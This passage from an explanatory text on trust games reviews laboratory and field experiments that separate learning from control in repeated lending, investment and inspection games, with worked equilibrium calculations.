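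The figure of 0.17 comes from Camerer and Weigelt's explanation of that discrepancy. Lenders might reasonably suspect that some borrowers with ordinary payoffs would repay anyway, and adding a "homemade" prior of 0.17 to the announced probability would make the observed behaviour rational. In the example, this addition delays the first defaults from round 4 to round 6. It matters even more when honest borrowers are rare. If only one borrower in ten were honest, nobody should lend in any of the eight rounds, because the lender would need to start with a belief of about 0.15 that the borrower will repay. Adding 0.17 raises her belief above that threshold, and ordinary borrowers then repay for certain in the first two rounds.

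Repayment by ordinary borrowers is good evidence of control. Their payoffs were the same in rounds 2 and 8, yet they repaid in round 2 and mostly defaulted in round 8, when they had little or nothing left to lose. A fixed habit of repaying would not produce that decline.

Lenders also stopped lending after a default, which is consistent with both the learning effect and the control effect. A lender learns from the default that the borrower is an opportunist, and by refusing to lend again she also carries out the threat that had kept him repaying.

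It is harder to explain why lenders held back in late rounds. A lender who treated the record as evidence of a fixed habit would be most confident after six repaid loans. A lender who refuses at that point might do so because she understands that the borrower's incentives are disappearing, or simply because she remembers that loans in round 7 went badly in earlier games.

### Learning about the borrower or about the game

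In *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho developed the second explanation into an alternative to the equilibrium account. Lenders in their model lend more readily when lending has paid off, both earlier in the current game and in the same round of previous games, rather than working out the probability that a borrower is honest. Some borrowers understand this and "teach" lenders to lend by repaying, until default becomes more profitable.

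Control works in this model without any learning about types. The borrower still repays to get future loans, but he influences the lender's expectations about lending rather than her beliefs about his type.

The three economists fitted one version of their model to 70% of the games in Camerer and Weigelt's data and used it to predict the rest. It predicted about 76% of the choices correctly, modestly better than the 72% for a version of the equilibrium model in which players make random errors. The estimated share of teachers among borrowers was 89%.

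The models' errors were more informative than their scores. The equilibrium model fitted best with a homemade prior of 0.91, which means that nearly every ordinary borrower was expected to act as if he preferred to repay. It therefore did not predict the sharp rise in defaults in rounds 7 and 8. The teaching model predicted that rise, but it still predicted too few defaults in the last round.

In *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information*, Anderhub, Engelmann and Güth eased two of these difficulties by having participants play several repeated games in succession, each with a new partner. A trustor learns little about her next partner from the last one, but her experience of the game carries over. If she becomes more cautious in late rounds with each new game, she has learned how such games tend to end. She is learning about her current partner if she becomes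 more confident during a game because he has honoured her trust.

The equilibrium's predictions are also hard to test because they are about individuals, while most experiments observe only how often a group does something. In round 7 of the lending example, ordinary borrowers should repay with probability 0.44. A group in which 44% always repay and 56% always default would produce the same average, even though nobody in it randomises. Anderhub and colleagues let participants choose probabilities explicitly, which made it possible to tell the two cases apart. They also used a robot as the trustworthy type, so its behaviour did not depend on whether a human subject understood his payoffs.

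In these data, a trustee who becomes less likely to honour trust as the end of the game approaches is responding to control. A constant probability below 1 would suggest habit or indecision, and a trustor could learn that probability from the trustee's past behaviour.

### Changing the temptation to default

A stricter test changes the payoffs and asks whether behaviour moves as the equilibrium predicts. Some of these predictions are strange. Suppose that the ordinary borrower's payoff from default rises from 150 to 200. Common sense suggests that lenders should become more careful. In the mixing phase, however, the lender's probability of lending has to leave the borrower indifferent between repaying now and defaulting now. If *x* is the probability of a loan in the next round, then

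200 + 10 = 60 + 200*x* + 10(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 0.74, compared with 0.64 before. Lenders should lend more often to a borrower who has more to gain from cheating them. The borrower should repay exactly as often as before, because his probabilities depend on the lender's payoffs and not on his own.

Neral and Ochs (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, tested predictions of this kind in a version of the lending game. With Camerer and Weigelt's payoffs, they got much the same results as Camerer and Weigelt had. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed systematically, but in the opposite direction from that predicted.

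A homemade prior could not explain this. In the calculation above, the probability of lending depends only on the borrower's payoffs. A different prior can make the mixing phase start earlier or later, but it cannot reverse the effect of a larger temptation during that phase. Neral and Ochs also found that the homemade prior estimated from Camerer and Weigelt's data was inconsistent with estimates from their own data. If the extra 0.17 measured a stable belief about people, it should have been similar in both experiments.

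The response to payoffs is still evidence of control, since changing the payoff from default doesn't change how many borrowers the experimenter has made honest. But the theory's account of how learning and control combine fails. People seem to look ahead, and cooperation collapses near the end roughly as the theory predicts, but this test gives little reason to believe that they randomize with the exact probabilities that would keep each other indifferent.

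### Starting small

In all these experiments, the trustor had to trust completely or not at all, and both players knew when the game would end. In *Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021), trustors could instead choose low, medium or high trust in each round, and the relationship continued after each round with probability 0.75.

One trustee in eight was a computer program that always honoured trust, and the trustors knew this. The payoffs in the baseline game were as follows.

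| Level of trust | Trustor, trustee if he honours it | Trustor, trustee if he abuses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 15 (no choice to make) | – |
| Low | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

From the second round on, the trustee's payoffs also shrank by a third each round. Together with the chance that the relationship ended, this made a payoff in the next round worth half as much to him as the same payoff now. By the formula for a known opportunist, steady high trust requires a discount factor of at least (80 − 42)/(80 − 15), or 0.58. Steady medium trust requires 0.63 and steady low trust 0.74. Because the trustee's discount factor was 0.5, the threat of losing the trustor's business could not keep an opportunist honest at any steady level of trust.

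The prospect of more trust can lead an opportunist to honour low trust. If he abuses it at once, he gets 42 and then 15 in every later round, which is worth 57 when each round counts half as much as the one before. If he honours it and the trustor moves up to medium trust, which he then abuses, he gets 22 now, 72 in the next round and 15 in every round after that. With the same discounting, this is worth 22 + 36 + 7.5 = 65.5, so he does better by honouring low trust first.

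An opportunist stops imitating the trustworthy type at medium trust. Abusing medium trust is worth 72 + 15 = 87 to him, while waiting to abuse high trust would bring only 36 + 40 + 7.5 = 83.5. Since an opportunist always abuses medium trust, a trustee who honours it must be trustworthy, and high trust is safe from then on.

The trustor risks less in this test if she starts with low trust. Compared with not trusting at all, she loses 4 if her trust is abused at the low level, 12 at the medium level and 24 at the high level. If every human trustee is an opportunist, her expected payoff over the whole relationship is 105 when she starts with low trust, 100 with medium trust and 91 with high trust, compared with 96 when she never trusts.

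Low trust separates the types only partly. In the equilibrium that Kartal and colleagues focus on, an opportunist honours it in the first round with probability 3/11. After he does, the trustor's belief in the trustworthy type rises from 12.5% to

0.125 / (0.125 + 0.875 × 3/11) ≈ 34%.

The trustor then either moves up to medium trust or repeats low trust once more before moving up, and she knows the trustee's type by the end of the third round at the latest. In the lending game, by contrast, the lender became less likely to lend as a clean record grew longer. Gradual increases are normally impossible when the number of remaining rounds shrinks, as it did in that game. In this game the expected number of remaining rounds stays constant, so the trustor can offer more as she learns more.

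### How often people started small, and what they earned

Kartal and colleagues ran the experiment with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. They tested the baseline and three variations, each in a version with graded trust and an all-or-nothing version without the low and medium levels. They analysed only play after the first ten relationships, by which time participants had some experience.

In every version of the graded game, low trust was the most common opening choice. To compare earnings, the researchers set the payoff without any trust at 0 and the payoff when high trust was always given and always honoured at 1. In the last two columns, the graded game comes first and the all-or-nothing game second.

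| Version | Trustors who started with low trust | Trustors' gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.1% | 0.08 / 0.12 | 0.33 / 0.46 |
| Abuse costs trustors more | 58.5% | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.27 / 0.31 |
| Honoured trust earns trustors less | 53.5% | 0.05 / 0.03 | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Honoured trust earns less, and three trustees in eight are programs that always abuse it | 68.5% | −0.01 / −0.14 | 0.13 / 0.01 |

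Many trustors also continued as the theory predicts. Over the first two rounds, 46% to 58% of their histories fitted an equilibrium strategy, compared with the 11% that random choices would produce. Over the first four rounds, 30% to 50% did, compared with less than 1% by chance. Given how trustees behaved, these strategies also earned trustors more than the common alternatives. Trustors earned the least when they started with high trust and maintained it until the first abuse.

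Even so, the trustors gained very little. In the baseline graded game they achieved 8% of the possible improvement over not trusting, while human trustees achieved 77% of theirs, partly by abusing trust after it had grown. The option to start small significantly increased joint earnings only in the last version, where some trustees were certain to cheat, and significantly reduced them in the baseline.

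The baseline result makes sense given how many human trustees were trustworthy. Full trust in the all-or-nothing game is profitable if only 3.8% of them honour trust against their financial interest, and a larger share did. Trustors who tested these trustees at low stakes first delayed gains they could have had immediately. In the last version, the required share was 41.7%, so most trustors in the all-or-nothing game refused to trust at all.

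The trustees' first-round choices show how much a trustor could learn from offering each level of trust. In the baseline, human trustees honoured low trust 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. The drop between low and high trust suggests that many were imitating the trustworthy type, and many said afterwards that they had honoured low trust in the hope of receiving more. This is a control effect, because they were responding to what the trustor might offer next.

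With the computer included, trustees honoured low trust 64% of the time, medium trust 39% and high trust 33%. If anyone who would honour high trust would also honour the lower levels, the chance that a trustee would honour high trust rises from 33% to about 52% once he has honoured low trust, and to about 85% once he has honoured medium trust. These figures are rough because they treat each trustee's disposition as fixed, but they show why passing an easy test justifies only a small increase in trust.

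A trustor's decision to raise the stakes can reflect either learning or control. She may have become more confident about the trustee, and she is also giving him the reward that made it worthwhile to honour low trust. Her move to high trust is easier to interpret. With these payoffs, steady high trust cannot discipline an opportunist, so she has good reason to offer it only if she believes that he is trustworthy.

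### Kindness as an explanation of late cooperation

Subjects bring their own dispositions into the laboratory. An ordinary borrower who repays a loan in round 8 gains nothing by it, so control cannot be his reason, and he may simply be kind. If enough subjects are kind, critics can object that kindness explains the late cooperation and perhaps much of the early cooperation too. In that case, the homemade prior would only be a label for behaviour the theory failed to predict.

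However, kindness alone does not easily explain why defaults were concentrated at the end, since a borrower who dislikes cheating should dislike it as much in round 2 as in round 8. The theory also requires only a few kind people, because opportunists will imitate them until near the end.

Andreoni and Miller (1993), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, separately varied whether subjects could build a reputation and how likely they thought it was that their opponent was altruistic. Subjects cooperated more in repeated games than in single ones, and more in early rounds than in late ones. Kindness that is the same in every game would not produce these differences. The responses strongly supported the equilibrium prediction, at least for the group as a whole. But when Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross ran a similar experiment in 1996, only 25% of subjects individually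 behaved as reputation building requires.

*Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) estimated the share of honest players from one-shot games, where players have no future rounds to consider. This is another way to answer the complaint that the share is chosen to make the theory fit. The paper then used data from 28 sessions of eight-round games to compare the teaching model with an equilibrium model that allows for errors. The teaching model again fitted slightly better. When researchers asked subjects directly what they expected others to do, the answers were extremely accurate, but this doesn't show how subjects arrived at their expectations.

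In the experiment by Kartal and colleagues, the share of human trustees who would honour trust against their interest was also unknown. The researchers calculated the minimum share needed to make all-or-nothing trust worthwhile, and varied this minimum from 3.8% to 41.7%. As it rose, the graded game did better relative to the all-or-nothing game, as predicted. This comparison does not require knowing the actual share of such trustees, provided that it is similar across the versions.

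Trustees may not have been equally trustworthy in the graded and all-or-nothing games, however. Those who faced high trust in the first round tended to honour it more often in the all-or-nothing game, although the payoffs after high trust were the same in both games. Kartal and colleagues offer two explanations. The incentives may have been harder to see in the all-or-nothing game, so that some trustees wrongly thought honouring trust would earn them more. But many trustees described themselves as wanting to cooperate, and frequent testing at low stakes may have made some of them less trustworthy by signalling that the trustor expected them to cheat.

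## Two trustors who share one trustee

In the lending games, a lender's refusal to lend after a default could reflect learning, control or both. In *Trust in triads*, Buskens and colleagues gave each trustee two trustors and varied whether the trustors could see each other's games. They used no computer players and gave no trustee special payoffs, so the trustors had to judge for themselves how many people honour trust when they gain nothing by it.

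### The triad experiment

Triads of two trustors and one trustee played the trust game for fifteen rounds, with the same payoffs as in the fifteen-round example. In every round, trustor 1 played first and trustor 2 second. In half of the triads, each trustor saw only her own games. In the other half, both trustors saw the result of every game as soon as it ended, so trustor 2 could know how the trustee had just treated trustor 1. Everyone knew what information the others received.

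The 72 subjects, most of them students, played for real money. Each took part in three fifteen-round games, once as trustor 1, once as trustor 2 and once as trustee, and never played with the same person in more than one game. They stayed in the same information condition throughout. This produced 72 triads and 2,160 trust games. The trustors placed trust in 1,542 of the trust games, or 71%.

In the equilibrium with a 5% prior and no shared information, each pair plays its own fifteen-round game, and an opportunist starts to mix in round 11. With shared information, he loses both trustors' trust if he abuses either one's, so he is in effect playing a single thirty-round game. He then starts to mix when five games remain, in trustor 2's game in round 13. Reliable behaviour should therefore last two or three rounds longer, and trustors who understand this should also keep trusting for longer.

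### Past, future and the second trustor

Suppose two trustors are both in round 8. The trustee has always honoured the first one's trust but has abused the second one's. If the first is more likely to trust the trustee now, this points to learning, because both have the same number of rounds left. Comparing trustors who have similar past experience with the trustee but different numbers of rounds left can reveal control.

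When the trustors share information, learning and control can also work through the other trustor. In presenting the experiment, Buskens and Raub measured this third-party control by comparing the two information conditions after adjusting for the records the trustors had seen. They looked only at control for the trustee, because he already knows his own type.

They estimated all these influences together, with these results:

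| Influence | Trustors | Trustees |
|---|---|---|
| Own past games | Trust more after honoured trust, less after abuse | – |
| The other trustor's past games | Trust more after honoured trust, less after abuse | – |
| More rounds still to play | Trust more | Honour trust more |
| Shared information, given the record | No effect | Honour trust more |
| Rounds 14 and 15 | Trust less, beyond the gradual decline | Honour trust less, beyond the gradual decline |

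The trustees' behaviour in the last two rounds is especially good evidence of control. When the trustors shared information, the drop in how often trustees honoured trust was larger in games with trustor 2 than in games with trustor 1. If the trustee abuses trustor 1 in round 15, trustor 2 can still refuse to trust him in the same round, but nobody can punish him for abusing trustor 2. In the 5% example, an opportunist would honour trustor 1's trust in that round a third of the time and would never honour trustor 2's. A general liking for honesty would not explain the larger drop with trustor 2, nor would tiredness, since both games belong to the same round.

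Shared information also affected trustees' behaviour more as fewer rounds remained. This makes sense if the prospect of future business with each trustor was enough to keep most trustees honest early on.

Trustors did not anticipate the trustee's better behaviour, though they rewarded it once they had seen it. Given the same record, they trusted no more with shared information than without it, and their trust did not start to decline any later.

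### What the number of remaining rounds cannot separate

Every game lasted fifteen rounds, so a trustor with three rounds to go had always played twelve. Boredom, or more time to think about the game, would therefore affect the estimate in the same way as a shorter future. Games of different lengths would help separate these explanations.

A harder problem is that a shorter future changes what the trustee's behaviour reveals. In the 5% example, honoured trust in round 5 leaves the trustor's belief about the trustee's type unchanged, while honoured trust in round 13 doubles it. If she is still trusting in round 14, she has become more confident that he is trustworthy but less confident that he will honour her trust. Her belief in the trustworthy type has risen to 25%, and an opportunist would honour trust with probability 1/3, so she puts the chance of honoured trust at

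0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50.

If her belief had stayed at 5%, the chance would have been 0.05 + 0.95 × 1/3, or about 0.37, compared with 1 in round 5. The loss of control therefore lowered the chance by 63 percentage points, and learning raised it by 13. An estimate of how trust falls as the end approaches can easily mix the two effects.

The estimated effect of past behaviour has the same weakness. A single number for the effect of an additional honoured round averages early rounds, from which the trustor should learn little, with late rounds, from which she should learn more. A test of the equilibrium account would have to let the effect of past behaviour vary with the number of rounds left. Buskens and colleagues made their data openly available in 2018, so other researchers can try this.

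The trustors' records also depended partly on their own choices. A trustor who likes to trust gives the trustee more chances to honour her trust, and she will probably trust again whatever she has learned. The statistical model allowed for lasting differences between trustors, which were small. As in the lending games, refusals after an abuse remain ambiguous.

The trustees' response to shared information has neither of these problems, because the experimenters decided who received the information. This response is therefore better evidence of control than the trustors' response to the number of remaining rounds.

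### Learning from another trustor or copying her

A trustor who sees another trustor do well may become more confident about the trustee, or she may just copy what the other trustor does. Barrera and Buskens separated these possibilities in an investment game, which lets people choose how much to trust. A trustor received 10 points in each round and could send any number of them to the trustee. The experimenters multiplied what she sent, usually by three, and the trustee chose how much to return.

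Each trustee dealt with two trustors at the same time. Some trustors learned both what the other trustor had sent and what she had got back. Others learned only what she had sent, so they could imitate her but could not see how the trustee had responded to her. The 282 subjects, 188 of them trustors, played three games of fifteen rounds. In the second game, each trustor received information only from a trustor dealing with a different trustee.

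Trustors with full information about their own trustee sent more points on average than those without it (7.21 against 6.44 in the first game and 7.35 against 6.42 in the third). The next table gives the estimated effect of each influence on the number of points a trustor sent, with the other influences held constant.

| What changes | First game | Second game | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more round to play | +0.22 | +0.51 | +0.41 |
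| It is the last round | −0.53 (not significant) | −1.48 | −3.83 |
| The other trustor sent 5 points more than she did last round (full information) | +0.56 | – | +1.20 |
| The trustee returned half as much again of what he received to the other trustor | +0.65 (weak) | – | −0.31 (not significant) |
| Extra effect of each remaining round with full information | −0.02 (not significant) | – | +0.05 (not significant) |

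In the fourth row, "half as much again" means an increase of 50 percentage points in the share returned, for example from 25% to 75%.

Trustors followed the other trustor's choices but took little account of how the trustee had treated her. They paid attention only to her choice in the previous round, while their own experiences with the trustee influenced them for much longer.

As in the triads, the trustees returned more when both trustors had full information, but the trustors did not anticipate it. Barrera and Buskens attribute the higher trust to the trustees' better behaviour, which seemed to come from concern for their reputation. Each trustor learned of this behaviour from her own dealings, and the trustors then copied each other's growing confidence. Information can therefore increase trust through control over trustees even if trustors never consider that control.

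The effect of third-party learning may have been weak because trustors had little useful evidence to learn from. Trustees tended to treat their two trustors alike, so each trustor learned little new from what the trustee returned to the other. The two trustors also chose simultaneously, whereas in the triads trustor 2 could learn about an abuse before making her own choice in the same round, which made the information more useful.

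Imitation alone cannot explain the triad results. The trustee can honour or abuse trust only if the other trustor has placed it, so a trustor who copied that choice would trust more after seeing either outcome. But trustors trusted less after they saw an abuse. Imitation may still have strengthened the effect of honoured trust, since the analysis did not estimate imitation separately.

In *Imitation and Learning under Uncertainty* (2007), an earlier experiment with invented situations, Barrera and Buskens found that information about a different trustee also influenced trustors. This influence almost disappeared in the investment game. They think that people who have information about their own trustee largely disregard what other trustees do.

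### Firms that buy IT products

Students who play for small sums may not behave like firms with a lot of money at stake. In *Spieltheoretische Modellierungen und empirische Anwendungen in der Soziologie*, Raub and Buskens combine a laboratory experiment, a field study of IT transactions by Dutch firms, and a vignette study, in which people judge descriptions of imaginary situations. The field study covers real transactions, but researchers cannot control which buyers know each other, as they can in a vignette study.

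Across these three kinds of study, Buskens and Raub find much the same pattern as in the triads. Trustees consistently respond to the sanctions that third parties could impose, but the comparison gives no general support for a matching response by trustors. The asymmetry is therefore not limited to the fifteen-round game.

The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment for the missing response to third-party control. A firm might look for a supplier that its business contacts know because the purchase is unusually risky. It would then have strong third-party control but still be cautious, so a comparison of firms could hide a real effect of control on trust. Buskens and Raub accept that such problems may explain the survey result but consider them much less plausible for the experiment, where the researchers created the network.

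Learning is better established. Kuiper, Buskens and colleagues (2013), in *Combining Statistical Evidence From Several Studies*, combined four studies of how trust depends on past exchange with the same partner. They treated these studies as a clear-cut example and invented harder cases to show what their method does when studies disagree. Barrera and van de Bunt (2009), in *Learning to trust*, measured trust and informal communication among employees four times. Employees learned to trust or distrust each other from their own experience and from colleagues they regularly talked to. Conversations between colleagues may contain much more information than the two numbers shown to a subject in the investment game.

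### Why trustors do not anticipate third-party control

Buskens and Raub suggest that trustors do not reason far enough ahead. A trustee only has to think, "If I cheat one trustor, both may refuse to trust me." A trustor has to imagine the trustee thinking this and conclude that he will behave better. Inexperienced subjects may not take that extra step.

This explanation is incomplete, because trustors did respond to the number of rounds they still had to play with the trustee, and that seems to require the same step. A trustor has to realise that the trustee will behave well because he fears losing her business. With third-party control, she must also predict another person's reaction, but this does not obviously require a different kind of reasoning.

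They may instead have learned from experience how games tend to end. In the investment game, the drop in the last round was not significant in the first game but reached almost four points by the third. Barrera and Buskens conclude that subjects first had to discover that trustees were likely to abuse trust at the end. (The information network also changed from game to game, always in the same order, so experience may not explain the whole difference.)

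Subjects had no similar chance to learn what shared information does. In the triads, each subject played either always with it or always without it. In the investment game, too, each trustor had full information about her own trustee either in both relevant games or in neither. She could see how her trustee behaved but not how much worse he would have behaved without the information. This could explain why trustors learned to fear the last round but not to rely on third-party control.

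Buskens and Raub tested their explanation by comparing trustors who had already played as trustees with trustors who had not. They found "some support" for the idea that trustors who had been trustees respond more to third-party control. However, each subject played every role once, so no trustor in the first game had been a trustee, and every trustor in the third game had. Experience of seeing the game from the trustee's side is therefore hard to distinguish from experience with the game in general.

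Buskens and Raub's other evidence comes from experts. In one vignette study, purchase managers did trust more when third parties gave them more control. These managers regularly deal with suppliers and know how much harm a damaged reputation does. In other research, professional footballers and chess grandmasters came closer to equilibrium play than students did. Both findings fit the theory that trustors need experience, but they do not show that a limit on the number of reasoning steps caused the students' mistake.

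In 2012 Buskens and colleagues published an extended replication of the triad experiment to study the role of experience. In *Investments in and returns on network embeddedness* (2019), Frey, Buskens and Corten list the replication among the few studies that found no effect of such networks on trust or related cooperation. The effect of shared information may therefore be less reliable than the original experiment suggests.

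### Paying to share information

If trustors cannot foresee the effects of shared information, they should have little reason to pay for it before a game begins. Frey, Buskens and Corten ran an experiment with 342 participants to test whether they would. Two trustors each played three games with the same trustee. The trustor and the trustee each earned 30 points without trust and 50 after honoured trust. If the trustee abused trust, the trustor earned nothing and an opportunistic trustee earned 100. A friendly trustee earned nothing from abusing trust, so he had no financial reason to do it.

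Each trustee had a 5%, 20% or 40% chance of being friendly, depending on the session, and participants knew this probability. In some games, the experimenters decided whether the trustors would share information. In others, the trustors could buy a link to share information for 20 points each if both agreed, or the trustee could buy it alone for 40 points.

The value of the link should depend on how common friendly trustees are. With these payoffs, a trustor in the last game needs to believe there is at least a 0.6 probability that the trustee is friendly, and each additional game multiplies this threshold by 0.6. Without the link, a trustor has three games ahead of her and needs a prior of 0.6³, or about 22%. With it, the trustee has six games at stake and the required prior falls to 0.6⁶, or about 5%. The second and third columns below show in how many of the six games trustors should be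 certain to trust if nobody has abused trust. The last two columns show the estimated effects, in percentage points, of the link when the experimenters imposed it.

| Friendly trustees | Without the link | With the link | Observed effect on trust | Observed effect on honouring trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 1 | +22 | +30 |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | +22 | +40 |
| 40% | 4 | 5 | +2 (not significant) | +19 |

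The link should matter most when 20% of trustees are friendly. When friendly trustees are rarer, there should be little trust even with six games, and when they are more common, trust is often possible without the link. The observed effects only partly fit this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when participants could choose whether to buy the link.

At 40%, as in the triad experiment, opportunistic trustees honoured trust more often with the link, but trustors did not trust more. At 5% and 20%, trustors did respond to the link. Participants in these sessions had played both with and without it, which fits the suggestion that trustors need to compare the two.

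The increase of 22 points reflects learning as well as control. Frey and colleagues left out games in which the trustor had already seen an abuse. In the remaining games, a trustor with the link knew that the trustee had cheated neither her nor the other trustor, so she had more evidence that he was trustworthy than a trustor without the link. Comparing each trustor's first decision, before she has any record to learn from, would come closer to isolating control.

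Trustors offered to pay for the link 49% of the time, but both had to agree, so they bought it in only 24% of games. They bought it before playing any trust game, so they must have expected some benefit. But a trustor may have wanted to hear about the other trustor's experiences, even if she never considered how the link would affect the trustee.

Overall, the link increased trust by about 10 percentage points more when the players could choose it than when the experimenters imposed it. Frey and colleagues suggest that the trustors who bought it were those who understood its effect on trustees, which would mean that only some people can anticipate third-party control. However, in every game without a purchased link, at least one trustor had declined to pay for it. If less trusting people were also less willing to buy, the link would seem to increase trust more than it did.

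When trustees could buy the link, a purchase was only weak evidence that a trustee was friendly. Friendly trustees bought it 29% of the time and opportunistic ones 25%. The difference was clearest where 40% of trustees were friendly, with 36% of the friendly trustees and 22% of the opportunistic ones buying it. By Bayes' rule, a purchase in that case should raise a trustor's belief that the trustee is friendly from 40% to only about 52%, below the 60% she would need to trust him in a single game. An opportunist can also have a reason to buy the link, because it makes his promise to behave well more credible while he still has games to play.

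The link raised the three players' combined earnings in the trust games in every condition, but those who paid for it often did not recover the cost. Trustors recovered their 20 points on average when 20% or 40% of trustees were friendly. Opportunistic trustees did not recover their 40 points on average in any condition, and friendly trustees did so only in the 5% condition, where only one of them had bought the link.

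## When the trustor must pay to check

In most of the games so far, trustors learned for free whether the trustee had honoured their trust. Outside the laboratory, this information often costs money. A company that buys clothes from a distant factory can't tell from the clothes whether the factory follows its safety rules, so it has to send an inspector.

Such checks can serve both learning and control. The trustor learns what the trustee did, or what state he is in, and the prospect of a check may deter him from abusing her trust. But the amount of checking that deters him may differ from the amount that lets her learn the most about him.

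### The lowest rate that deters an opportunist

Suppose the trustor knows that the trustee is an opportunist. They play the trust game with the same payoffs as before, the relationship has no fixed end, and his discount factor is 0.9. She learns her own payoffs only when the relationship is over, so until then she can detect abuse only by checking. After each round she checks with some probability, and he cannot predict which rounds she will check. She keeps trusting him until she discovers an abuse, after which she never trusts him again.

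By abusing her trust once, he gains 40 − 20 = 20. If she discovers it, he gets 10 instead of 20 in every later round, and the present value of that loss is

0.9 × 10 + 0.9² × 10 + … = 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90.

If she checks with probability *q*, he expects to lose 90*q* by abusing her trust. He gains 20 from the abuse, so checking deters him if *q* is at least 20/90, or about 22%. In general, this minimum rate is the gain from one abuse divided by the present value of the future dealings he would lose if she discovered it.

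If abuse paid him 80 instead of 40, his gain would be 60 and she would have to check 67% of the time. If the gain were above 90, no rate would be enough, because he would abuse her trust even if he were certain that she would find out. The trustee's patience matters as well:

| Discount factor | Present value of what he would lose | Lowest rate for a gain of 20 | Lowest rate for a gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
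| 0.8 | 40 | 50% | None is enough |
| 0.9 | 90 | 22% | 67% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 11% | 32% |

A longer record does not lower the rate, because after a hundred honoured rounds the trustee still compares a gain of 20 with a possible loss of 90, just as a newcomer would.

The lowest rate also stays the same if the temptation and the future rewards grow together. If the trustor responds to the trustee's good record by making every deal ten times as large, he could gain 200 from an abuse and would lose 900 if she discovered it, so the lowest rate is still 22%. An abuse would now cost her ten times as much, however, so a mistake about the rate would be more serious. If she gives him access to larger sums without offering him more future business, she has to check more often.

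The 22% figure also depends on her never forgiving him. If she refuses to trust him for only five rounds after an abuse, he loses about 37 and she must check 54% of the time. With three rounds of punishment she must check 82% of the time, and with two rounds even checking every time is not enough.

She must also be right about how long he expects the relationship to last. Suppose he secretly knows when it will end and gives all the remaining rounds equal weight, while she goes on trusting him and checking 22% of the time. He will then abuse her trust in each of the last five rounds, or until she catches him, because he no longer has enough to lose.

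### What the trustor learns from a check

Now suppose the trustor doesn't know the trustee's type. If she checks at least 22% of the time, both types behave the same way, so a clean result doesn't change her belief and the checks work only through control.

If she checks only 10% of the time, an opportunist expects to lose 9 from an abuse that earns him 20, so he abuses her trust in every round. A single check then reveals his type, provided that she doesn't check less often after a clean result. She learns more from each check than she did at the higher rate, but only because opportunists are cheating her between checks.

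Her belief about his type still affects whether deterrence is worth paying for. Let π be the probability she gives to the trustworthy type, and let each check cost her *k*. If she checks at the 22% rate, she gets 20 in every round and pays 2*k*/9 on average. If she trusts without ever checking, only a trustworthy trustee honours her trust, so she expects 20π. Checking is the better of these two policies if

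20(1 − π) > 2*k*/9, which means *k* < 90(1 − π).

At π = 0.6 she should pay up to 36 for a check, but at π = 0.95 she should pay only up to 4.5. As she becomes more confident that he is trustworthy, she may reasonably decide to accept the risk of abuse and stop checking. But her confidence does not reduce the rate of checking needed to deter an opportunist.

The calculation also assumes that the trustor will carry out the checks. If the trustee always honours her trust, each check costs her money and finds nothing, so she would rather skip it. Knowing this, he has no reason to behave. In a single-round version, which game theorists call an inspection game, both players therefore randomise in equilibrium. The trustee misbehaves just often enough to make a check worth its cost, and the trustor checks just often enough to make him indifferent between behaving and misbehaving.

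### An experiment with free checks

The doctoral thesis *Checking and Temporal Embeddedness in Indefinitely and Finitely Repeated Asymmetric Trust Games* (Dirkmaat, 2010) tested whether checks increase trust. Chance partly determined the trustor's payoff in the experiments, so she couldn't be sure from it what the trustee had done. She got a high payoff three times in four if he honoured her trust and one time in four if he abused it. In some games she could check what he had done. She had to decide whether to check before she saw her payoff, and the trustee then learned whether she had checked.

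Checks were free because Dirkmaat wanted subjects to use them often enough for him to study their effect. His results can therefore show whether checks help, but not how much people would pay for them.

In one experiment, 114 subjects played an open-ended game of at least five rounds, with a 5/6 chance of another round after the fifth and each later round. In a second experiment, 164 subjects played exactly ten rounds. Everyone played both with and without the option to check, and in both roles. At the start of each session, subjects made choices for a single-round game. Dirkmaat classified trustees as honest if they honoured trust in that game and trustors as trustful if they placed trust.

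Without checks, a trustor can deter an opportunist only by punishing him for low payoffs, including those that come from bad luck. In the open-ended game, even the harshest punishment rule would keep him honest only if the discount factor were at least 0.98. If she checked every round, 0.65 would be enough. The actual continuation probability was 0.83, so opportunists should have honoured trust only in the games with checks.

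In the ten-round game, the prediction depends on what share of trustees the trustor expects to be honest. If she expects 25%, opportunists should begin to mix in round 3 without checks and in round 6 with checks. They should always abuse trust in the last four rounds without checks, but only in the last round with checks. The next table shows what subjects did.

| | Without checks | With checks |
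|---|---|---|
| Open-ended game: trustors who trusted | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| Open-ended game: trustees who honoured trust | 42.3% | 50.4% |
| Ten-round game: trustors who trusted | 50.5% | 63.8% |
| Ten-round game: trustees who honoured trust | 64.4% | 76.0% |

The ten-round results clearly support the prediction. Both increases were significant, and trustors earned about 7% more with checks and trustees about 8% more. The open-ended game provides weaker evidence. Trustors placed trust equally often with and without checks, and Dirkmaat found an increase only after adjusting for the order of the games, the round and the trustor's type. The improvement among trustees was significant only at the 10% level.

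Trustors used the free checks in 86% of the rounds in which they trusted in the open-ended game, and in 78% of such rounds in the ten-round game. This was far more often than they needed to deter abuse. From the fifth round of the open-ended game, an opportunist could gain 22 from an abuse and would lose 12 × (5/6)/(1 − 5/6) = 60 if the trustor discovered it and never trusted him again, so checks in 37% of rounds would have deterred him. Yet trustees honoured trust only about half the time.

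One likely reason is that trustors forgave too easily. In just 9 of 114 pairs, the trustor trusted until she first discovered an abuse and then refused for good. About 69% of trustors' decisions fitted a milder rule, under which the trustor punishes an abuse but may later trust again. If trustees expected short punishments, even very frequent checks may not have deterred them.

Luck also weakened the link between abuse and punishment. Trustors who had checked and found that the trustee had honoured their trust were more likely to trust him again if they had also received the high payoff. In both experiments, some trustors kept trusting after discovering an abuse if their payoff had been high. Dirkmaat notes that people would behave this way if they repeated whatever had earned them a high payoff last time.

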